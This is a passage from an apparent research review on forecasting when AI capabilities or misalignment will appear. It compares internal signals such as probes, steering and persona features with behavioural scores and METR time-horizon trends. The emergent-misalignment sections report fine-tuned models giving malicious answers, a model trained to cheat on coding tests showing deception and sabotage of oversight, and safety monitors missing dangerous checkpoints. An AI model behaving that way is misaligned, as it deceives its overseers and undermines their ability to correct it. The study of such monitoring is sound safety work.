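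Failure may also become harder to predict in stronger models. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.662 between a model's capability and how well its early behaviour predicted which attempts would fail. The AUROC within tasks was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. These predictors used behaviour rather than hidden states, but the result suggests that a threshold set on weak agents may not work on stronger ones.

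### Comparing checkpoints

None of these seven studies tracks an internal measure across checkpoints or successive generations of a model and compares it with later gains on long tasks. At most, they compare finished models, such as Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. They therefore do not show whether a longer internal horizon appears before an agent becomes competent, at the same time, or not at all.

Researchers could test this by feeding the same recorded runs to successive checkpoints, so that each one processes identical text. They would then check whether a probe learns to separate good from bad attempts at the same task before the model can complete such tasks itself. The runs that Silva and colleagues collected are public and include up to ten attempts per task. The experiment would also need a negative run for comparison.

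## Abilities that can be drawn out from inside before ordinary prompts show them

Causal tests, in which researchers change a model's activations, can also give early warning. For example, boosting the "accountant" features in mid-sized Qwen-3 models made them much more likely to write "an" on items they had failed. If such a change produces an ability that ordinary prompts do not, the ability may soon appear in ordinary use. That inference is safe only if the change does not itself supply the missing ability.

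### Small blue circles

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models to draw circles. Diffusion models generate an image by gradually removing noise. Each model's input was a list of numbers giving the circle's colour and size. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles. The researchers then tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle, a combination they had never seen.

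They took checkpoints from five training runs and asked for a small blue circle in three ways. Plain prompting used the same kind of input as training. Overprompting exaggerated the colour, asking for a stronger blue than usual. The third method changed the model's internal representation of the input, h:

h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

Here h_blue and h_large are the components of h along the directions for "blue" and "large", and α and β set the strength of the change.

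With plain prompts, the model drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps in some runs, but never did in others. The internal intervention worked in all five runs from about step 6,000. In the runs where plain prompts eventually worked, the intervention worked about 2,000 steps earlier, or a quarter of the time the ability took to appear with plain prompts. The intervention did not work before about step 6,000, which suggests that it was not simply adding the missing ability.

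But overprompting worked just as early and needs no access to the model's internals, so a developer who tried stronger prompts would have had the same warning. Park and colleagues also counted the best result over several strengths for both special methods. That is a fair way to find out whether an ability exists, but it gives these methods more chances than a single plain prompt gets.

The number of false alarms depends on which event the alarm is meant to predict. If the event is success with plain prompts, the alarm was false in every run where plain prompting never worked. This also happened with a model trained on photographs of the faces of men with and without hats, and of women without hats. The model could produce women with hats under internal intervention from about 500,000 steps, but still could not do so with plain prompts after 2 million. Park and colleagues distinguish competence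 (having an ability) from performance (using it when asked), and the alarm was correct if the event is competence. For a dangerous ability, competence may be the better event to predict, since a user might find a prompt that works.

The hidden ability also appeared suddenly, unlike the gradual internal progress in Nanda and colleagues' grokking network. The intervention gives early warning that the model will succeed with plain prompts, but it can detect the hidden ability only once the model has it.

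### Steering a base model into reasoning

A base model has only been pre-trained on text. Developers can turn it into a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. One way is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts whose answers a program confirms are correct. Another is distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions.

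Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked how much of the improvement they could reproduce by steering the base model. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the reasoning model's activations for each sentence it writes, and train a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a network that redescribes activations using a few features. With only 5 to 15 features available, each comes to represent a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result or backtracking.
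2. Run the reasoning model's solutions through the base model, and find the tokens where the two models predict different continuations.
3. For each type of step, train a vector that makes the reasoning model's next token more likely when added to the base model's activations. (As with probes, the autoencoder's own directions may not steer well.)
4. Let the base model solve new problems. Whenever the two models disagree about the next token, use the reasoning model's activations to choose which vector to add.

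The result is the share of the gap that steering closes:

gap recovered = (steered − base) / (reasoning − base)

For four models trained with reinforcement learning, steering the base model recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models, on average across three sets of maths problems, while changing only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Recovery was lower for the two larger models on the harder sets, between 49% and 60%. In tests on two of the pairs, steering in random directions made the base model worse, and choosing the type of reasoning step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform.

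This is good evidence about what training changed, but a developer could not have used the method to forecast the change, because it requires the finished reasoning model, which does not exist before reinforcement learning. The vectors come from that model, and it also has to run alongside the base model to determine when to add them.

The result also depends heavily on which reasoning model supplies the vectors. Venhoff and colleagues steered the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with three sets of vectors. The table shows the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

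| Source of vectors | Training | Base | Steered | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |

A developer who had only the second set would have badly underestimated what this base model could become. Llama-3.1-8B is a more extreme case, since steering lowered its score from 45.6% to 44.0% while distillation raised it to 94.3%. Across the four distilled models, the average recovery works out at about 8%. The paper's summary gives 11%, which matches its results only if QwQ-32B is included. A model may therefore still improve greatly with further training even when steering fails.

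A real forecast would need vectors from another source. A developer could take them from the previous generation's reasoning model, apply them to a new base model using a timing rule that does not depend on the new reasoning model, and record a prediction before training begins. Venhoff and colleagues' experiment does not show whether this would work.

Tracking internal representations during reinforcement learning might not help either. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that this training improves results by altering the distribution of final outputs, without changing the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. So a probe for such errors could show no change while the model's success rate rose.

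### Sampling the same model many times

A much simpler way to look for hidden abilities is to let the base model try each problem many times. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail a single test, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Repeated sampling requires a reliable way to check answers, but no access to activations.

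Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths and tested it on problems held out from training:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
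| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became more reliable, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. After reinforcement learning, a similar model solved 19 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, while the base model could solve those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Distillation, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

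Other researchers found cases where reinforcement learning did more. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model never fully solved in 128 attempts, so sampling would have given no warning that it would solve them all after reinforcement learning in stages. In *KARL* (2026), which trained agents to search for information, the trained model did better with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen. Sixteen is a low limit, though, since Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

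In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. During training, the model typically attempts each problem eight times. A problem it solves even once is almost certain to be solved within 256 attempts, so more training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. They tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

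A problem that the model solves 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of producing no success in 256 attempts, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the problems that seem newly solved. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their full method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, which is three more problems out of 30, but by at most 0.4 percentage points on three other tests. Reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve new problems, but in standard maths training this effect looks small compared with the gain in reliability.

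*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides that matters most for long tasks. The chance of getting every step of a task right falls exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a model gets each of 50 steps right 80% of the time, independently. It completes the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. The model can now complete a new task even though it could already do every step. To get a warning, a developer would have to sample the steps separately, which requires knowing what they are and being able to check them.

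### Whether sampling gives a forecast

Samples from a base model are available before reinforcement learning starts, unlike Venhoff and colleagues' vectors. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from pre-training and found that those with higher pass@k beforehand generally scored higher afterwards. But later checkpoints tend to be better in many ways, so other measures of progress might predict the result as well. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes using pass@k at large k to choose which fine-tuned model to put through reinforcement learning.

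Sampling a base model is better at showing which abilities training might improve than how much they will improve. In Yue and colleagues' study, the base model solved 69.1% of the test problems within 256 attempts, but 450 steps of training brought its single-attempt score to only 28.3%. Improvement also depends on how the model is trained, so the same sampling result can precede very different outcomes. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time before training. Training failed when only complete successes earned a reward, but rewards for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%.

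*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined individual problems that two base models solved in at most 25 of 256 attempts. Independent post-training runs tended to improve performance on the same problems, and results from models that had already been post-trained predicted these gains better than signals available before post-training. A developer could therefore use results from a first run to forecast a second, but would have no such results to forecast the first.

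Brief fine-tuning is another behavioural way to find out what a model is close to learning. Intervening on a model's internals is worth the extra work only if it gives more warning than behavioural methods, and neither Park and colleagues nor Venhoff and colleagues show that it does.

### A persona feature that rose while the test read zero

OpenAI researchers have reported an internal signal that changed before the results of a standard behavioural test did. The signal concerns a disposition (what a model tends to do) rather than a capability. GPT-4o could already write malicious text, and the researchers examined whether fine-tuning would make it do so unprompted.

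Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. One of them, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Boosting it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better, so the feature has a causal effect on the behaviour.

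The researchers next fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones, which were either insecure code or subtly wrong health advice. In both cases, the feature became substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code.

The warning appeared at a lower share of bad data, not earlier in training. A separate model was trained for each share of bad examples, and the models trained on 5% bad data did not go on to fail the test. If the alarms were meant to predict misbehaviour by the same model, they were false. They were still useful as warnings about the data, because larger shares of it did produce misalignment. The test score came from 44 prompts and a strict grader, so a larger sample might have revealed rare malicious answers at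 5%.

A second case suggests that the feature can detect something the main test misses. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding problems. The model still scored 0% for misalignment on the main test, but the feature was more active than in a comparison model, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight. Fine-tuning on certain human-written datasets produced slightly incoherent models that sometimes gave malicious answers, but the feature was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon.

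The researchers had found the feature by studying models that were already misaligned. When they used only the fine-tuning examples, without the misalignment test, it still ranked among the 100 features whose activity rose most. But someone would have to recognise its importance in that list, and the steering test requires knowing which behaviour to look for. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) partly avoids this reliance on hindsight by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists.

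Later studies differ on how dependable such signals are. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open-weight models, and boosting single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the behaviour itself was sensitive to minor properties of the training data. The apparent recovery of misaligned models after a few good examples was largely an effect of how long the example answers were. The paper reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures.

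*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks a fixed set of trait directions across the checkpoints of a fine-tuning run and compares their drift with measured misbehaviour. This design can measure how many training steps of warning the drift gives, which Wang and colleagues' data mixtures cannot. Measuring false alarms would also require runs in which misbehaviour never develops.

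## How to score a warning signal and choose its metric

A signal can score very well on one metric and still be nearly useless as a warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tested its monitor on datasets not used to build it, with a checkpoint every ten training steps. The monitor distinguished checkpoints with more than 6% misaligned answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.989. But of the 24 runs that crossed the 6% line, it raised the alarm before the crossing in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The median lead time was zero, so the monitor typically detected the crossing when it happened rather than predicting it.

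Scoring checkpoints one at a time also penalises early warnings. The monitor flagged five checkpoints where misalignment was still below 6%, and these counted as false positives. But all five came from runs that later crossed the threshold, so the warnings were correct.

### What to fix in advance

Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, review early warnings of climate tipping points. They point out that nobody can test a prediction that a system will tip at some unspecified time. "This model will learn to plan" has the same defect. A testable version would be "this model will solve half of these 50-step tasks within the next 10,000 training steps". To score such a forecast, a developer has to settle five things before the run starts:

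- The event is a stated score on a stated behavioural test.
- The alarm rule says which signal to read, how often, and what value triggers the alarm.
- The lead time is the time of the event minus the time of the alarm. An alarm after the event earns nothing, and an event without an alarm is a miss.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the event in which the alarm goes off. The developer sets the highest rate she will accept.
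- The interval is the range of dates in which the event should fall, with the share of events it is meant to contain.

A lower alarm threshold gives earlier warnings but more false positives. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a threshold of one standard deviation gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but the false-positive rate was above 50%. With a threshold of two standard deviations, the false-positive rate was about 10%, and the alarm detected up to 65% of real transitions.

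Du Plessis and colleagues recommend summarising such results as informedness:

informedness = share of events caught + share of non-events left alone − 1

The stricter threshold scores up to 0.65 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.55. An alarm that always goes off scores 0, as does one that never goes off. Plain accuracy is much less useful for rare events, because if only 5% of runs have the event, an alarm that never goes off is right 95% of the time.

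Forecasts that give a probability need a different score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Forecasters can lower their score by being better calibrated and by better distinguishing runs that will have the event from runs that won't. A forecaster who says "5%" before every run is perfectly calibrated if 5% of runs have the event, but her forecasts don't show which runs are more likely to have it.

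The lead time needed depends on the response. Du Plessis and colleagues count both the time needed to reach a decision and the time before the action takes effect. If a developer needs three days to decide to pause a run and two more to strengthen its security, four days' notice is too short.

### An absolute threshold for the event

Dating a capability by the point where a run reaches half of its own highest score puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale, but it makes the date depend on later readings. Howe tried this rule and had to abandon it twice. In one Pythia model, an unusually high reading late in training raised the maximum and so changed the date of an event that had happened long before.

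Defining the event as the point where a run's score reaches half of its own maximum creates two problems. A developer cannot know the maximum until the run is over, so they could not use this rule to tell whether the event had happened yet. Also, any run whose score rises from zero eventually reaches half of its maximum, even if that maximum is 2%, so almost every run has the event and hardly any runs without it remain for measuring false alarms.

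Howe replaced it with a fixed criterion, which required repetition to lower the model's loss by at least 2 nats at two consecutive tests. A drop of 2 nats makes the correct token about seven times as likely on average. Requiring two tests prevents a single lucky reading from counting as the event.

### What negative runs are for

A correlation between the time of the alarm and the time of the event can only include runs in which the event happened, so it cannot reveal false alarms. It also does not measure lead time, as Howe's loss rule showed.

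Du Plessis and colleagues describe this as a form of the prosecutor's fallacy. A signal that came before 95% of known transitions may be followed by a transition much less than 95% of the time, because it might be just as common in systems where nothing happens. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the usual warning signals without ever having a critical transition.

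But not every run without the event is a fair test. Howe distinguishes runs that ended too soon, runs that had learned the wrong structure, and runs built so that the capability could not form. An alarm in a run that ended too soon may have been right, since the capability might have appeared with more training. Counting it as a false alarm would penalise the signals that give the longest notice.

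### Jumps that come from the score

The choice of behavioural score determines when the event happens and how sudden it looks. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with the same probability, and its errors are independent. The chance of getting all ten right is that probability to the tenth power:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
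|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

As a model's accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70%, the model improves a great deal, but its score on whole tasks hardly changes. That score then rises from 3% to 60% as accuracy on each step goes from 70% to 95%. A small test makes the change look even more abrupt, because a model that gets each step right 60% of the time has a better than even chance of failing every task in a set of 100 and appearing to have no ability.

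In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many reported jumps arise in this way. They tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. Performance seemed to jump with model size when only exact answers counted, but it improved smoothly when the score was the number of wrong tokens. With more test problems, even the small models scored above chance on exact answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of previously reported jumps appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Schaeffer et al. also produced jumps in image networks by choosing a suitably strict score.

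An example from Krakauer and colleagues shows how much this can explain. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. If the answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the models got each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. The last increase is still large, but the third model is also about 13 times bigger than the second.

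Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replies that people often want the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and giving partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He accepts that a smoother score would be valuable if it predicted the exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He also notes that even the loss has a sharp kink on one task, converting text to a phonetic alphabet.

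Other replies question whether smoother scores remove the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored checkpoints on two sets of exam questions by accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after pre-training loss fell below a certain level.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) suspected that the usual practice of training one model per size was part of the problem. They trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The split remained when the team scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which has no threshold. The typical run jumped from failure to success at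 a certain size, but the share of successful runs had been rising gradually from much smaller sizes.

So Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo were probably right about many of the jumps, but some models really do either learn a skill or fail to. If the score causes the jump, a graded score should start moving earlier and give warning. When chance decides which runs succeed, a few successes among many small models are a warning about larger ones.

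### A cheaper warning from behaviour

An internal signal should have to beat the best graded behavioural score, because the graded score is usually much easier to obtain. It needs no probe or known mechanism, and often no access to activations. The comparison is fair only if both signals have the same false-alarm rate.

A developer looking for early movement should record the plain log-probability of the correct answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual multiple-choice questions across five families of models. On one science test, this log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 100%, the share of questions above that threshold fell to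 about 40%. The Brier score did no better, and accuracy did worse. These three scores depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options as well, which fluctuates as models grow.

For long tasks, the obvious graded score is accuracy on single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how strongly this affects the length of task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p and any error is fatal, the model completes half of all tasks of length

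H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model completes each step independently with probability p, it has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task at p = 0.99 and a 693-step task at p = 0.999. A single-step test would barely detect this improvement, even though the model could handle tasks ten times as long.

But the formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, and Sinha and colleagues found that it falls over the course of a task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. Accuracy fell partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Written reasoning removed the second effect. A developer who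 measured only first-step accuracy would have expected models to complete long tasks sooner than they could. It would be better to measure accuracy on steps late in a task, with the model's own errors left in the conversation.

A graded score can also change without helping to predict when an event will happen. In Howe's first set of runs, copying improved slightly before it improved suddenly, but the timing of the slight improvement had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the timing of the sudden one. The internal signal was clearly useful in those runs. In the Qwen-3 models that choose between "a" and "an", by contrast, plotting success against model size gave as much warning as the planning features did.

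### Choosing an internal measure

Internal measures also have scoring problems. A probe that is almost perfect at the first checkpoint, like Xun's on Pythia, has little room to show later improvement. Strict scoring, such as counting a five-move prediction only if every move is right, can make a plan seem to appear suddenly when the probe has been improving steadily. Scoring each move separately avoids this, but probe errors can still be a poor guide to how far ahead a model computes.

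A causal test comes closer to showing that the network uses a representation, but its result depends on how researchers measure the effect. Suppose an intervention adds 2 to the log-odds of the right answer. This raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 0.1% to only about 0.7%. A researcher who counts how often the model's top answer changes would see a strong effect in the first case and none in the second. Early checkpoints typically give the right answer a low probability, and they matter most for a warning, so log-odds are the better measure.

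Mutual information can pick up relationships that a linear probe misses, but it is hard to estimate. Researchers usually have to compress the activations first, which can discard the relevant part. With too few examples, the estimate comes out too high because chance patterns count as information. Dividing each value by the largest in the same run, as one study of planning did, causes the same problem as dating events by a run's own maximum.

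Circuit scores measure one part of a known mechanism, such as how strongly a head attends to the previous token. They need no labelled examples of the capability and have given the best forecasts so far. But they miss models that gain the same ability through a different mechanism, as Qwen-3 does when it rhymes with little planning. They also give false alarms when the part has another use, as happened with Howe's trap language. When the mechanism is known, a circuit score is the best choice for the alarm, along with a causal test to check that the part does what it should. When the mechanism is unknown, a probe is easier to build, but the developer has less reason to expect the capability to follow its signal.

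### How often an alarm is right

Howe's combined alarm stayed silent in all 33 negative runs, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate at about 8.7%. If the true rate is f, the chance of 33 silent runs in a row is (1 − f)³³, which falls to 5% at that bound. The trait-space monitor raised no alarms in the 12 test runs that stayed below its line, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of 22%.

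What a developer wants to know is how likely the capability is once the alarm has gone off. That also depends on how likely it was beforehand:

P(arrival given alarm) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Here b is the chance that the capability arrives in a given run, s is the share of arrivals that the alarm catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose the alarm catches every arrival and f is 8.7%. If b is 5%, the capability arrives in 50 of 1,000 runs, and the alarm catches all 50. It also gives about 83 false alarms in the other 950 runs, so 50 of the 133 alarms are right, or 38%. If b is 50%, there are 500 correct alarms and about 43 false ones, so 92% are right. An alarm with the same s and f is therefore less reliable when the capability is less likely to arrive.

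These figures are worst cases. If the true false-alarm rate were 1%, the alarm would be right 84% of the time even at a 5% chance of arrival. To guarantee that it would be right 90% of the time at that chance, a developer would need about 510 negative runs without a single false alarm. The calculation also assumes that the developer's next run resembles the runs that produced the 8.7%, which trained small models on artificial languages.

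An alarm that is right 38% of the time can still be worth acting on, since it has raised the probability of the event it warns of more than sevenfold. Responding makes sense if it costs less than 38% of the loss it would prevent. A week of extra testing might easily meet that condition, but abandoning a large training run might not. Du Plessis and colleagues add that a developer should take any action that has benefits and no costs without waiting for an alarm.

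The chance of arrival, b, is the hardest number to estimate for a capability that no model has shown. Climate researchers estimate such chances from simulations, the distant past and expert judgement. AI developers have expert judgement and trends in earlier models, but neither is very precise, so it would be sensible to report an alarm's reliability for several values of b.

### One run, no blocked runs and a changing recipe

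A frontier developer trains only one large model per recipe, so it cannot estimate a typical lead time from 30 copies. Zhao and colleagues offer a partial substitute, which is to retrain part of a finished model many times. They reset the last attention layer and output layer of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% questions, almost every copy scored close to zero. With 10%, some copies failed and others could at least answer in the right format, so a single copy would not have revealed the odds of either outcome. Above 20%, all 80 copies performed at about chance or better.

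This takes much less compute than training 80 models from scratch, but all the copies share their lower layers. Comparing them shows how much chance affects what the top of the network learns. A precursor in an early layer, such as a previous-token head, would start out the same in every copy.

Smaller models trained on the same data are another substitute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models pre-trained to the same loss on the same data have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size and architecture. A developer could then calibrate her alarm on small models and express its timing in terms of loss. However, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

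She could also get more from the one large run by forecasting each of the many separate abilities the model gains during training and averaging the Brier scores. The forecasts would not be independent, since one change in the data might delay all the abilities, but they would at least show whether her method works on abilities she can already test.

Nobody is likely to train a frontier model that is designed to fail, so blocked runs have to be small or start from an existing model. The trait-space study is a good example of the second kind. It took a set of prompts with dangerous answers, used GPT-4o to write a harmless answer to each prompt, and fine-tuned the same four models on each version. The harmless versions also moved the models' activations, in one model by 72% as much as the dangerous ones did, yet misaligned answers stayed below 0.5%. The monitor wrongly flagged only 0.9% of the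 safe checkpoints. Because the runs differed only in the answers, the monitor could not have succeeded merely by detecting that someone had altered the training. For a long-horizon capability, a developer might compare training on complete records of long tasks with training on the same records cut into short, shuffled pieces. The developer would still have to check that the second model failed to gain the capability.

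Changes in the training recipe may be the hardest of the three problems. When the trait-space researchers switched from training a small set of added weights to training all the weights, their monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC above 0.92, but at its original threshold it missed about 22% of the dangerous ones. On a larger, previously unseen Qwen model, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint. Howe's grokking forecasters had similar problems.

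Developers can reduce this risk by stating lead times as a ratio rather than a fixed number of steps, and by repeating the calibration on small models whenever the recipe changes. Recalibration cut the share of missed checkpoints on the larger Qwen model from 100% to 16%. But the researchers used new runs in which the model had become misaligned, and no such runs would exist for a capability that no model has yet gained.

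## How forecasting from benchmarks compares

Forecasters who work from benchmarks test each new model's behavior, plot the results against release dates and extend the trend line. They don't need a probe, negative runs or a known mechanism.

### From task times to a trend

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. It tests agents mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the method works as follows:

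1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If there is no reliable time, it uses an estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.
4. It plots the human time at which the curve crosses 50% against the model's release date, and fits an exponential trend to these points.

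The curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR requires each task to be a coherent unit, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

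An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This variation helps explain why horizons at 80% success are so much shorter than those at 50%. They were about five times shorter in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method. They would be only about three times shorter if every step carried the same independent risk of a fatal error, as in Sinha and colleagues' formula.

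The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year, compared with 3.3-fold for doubling every seven months.

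The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, so the trend may be a good guide to progress on checkable work but a poor guide to progress on tasks such as choosing a research direction.

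### A forecast and what followed

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how her forecast from this trend turned out. On 14 January 2026, she predicted the longest 50% horizon any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she raised her median to 24 because recent progress might have been faster than the trend. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

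In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a 40-hour work week, it had reached her 80th percentile by November, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Results that high should occur about one time in five, so this one forecast does not show that she was badly calibrated. The horizon would have to more than double again to reach her March guess.

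The more recent trend would have given a very accurate forecast. Five hours grows to 40 after a year if it doubles every four months, but to only about 16 if it doubles every seven. Most of the error in January therefore came from not knowing which doubling time to use. More analysis of the same data would not have shown which was right. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models to METR's results. The models matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

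### Errors in the horizon and in the slope

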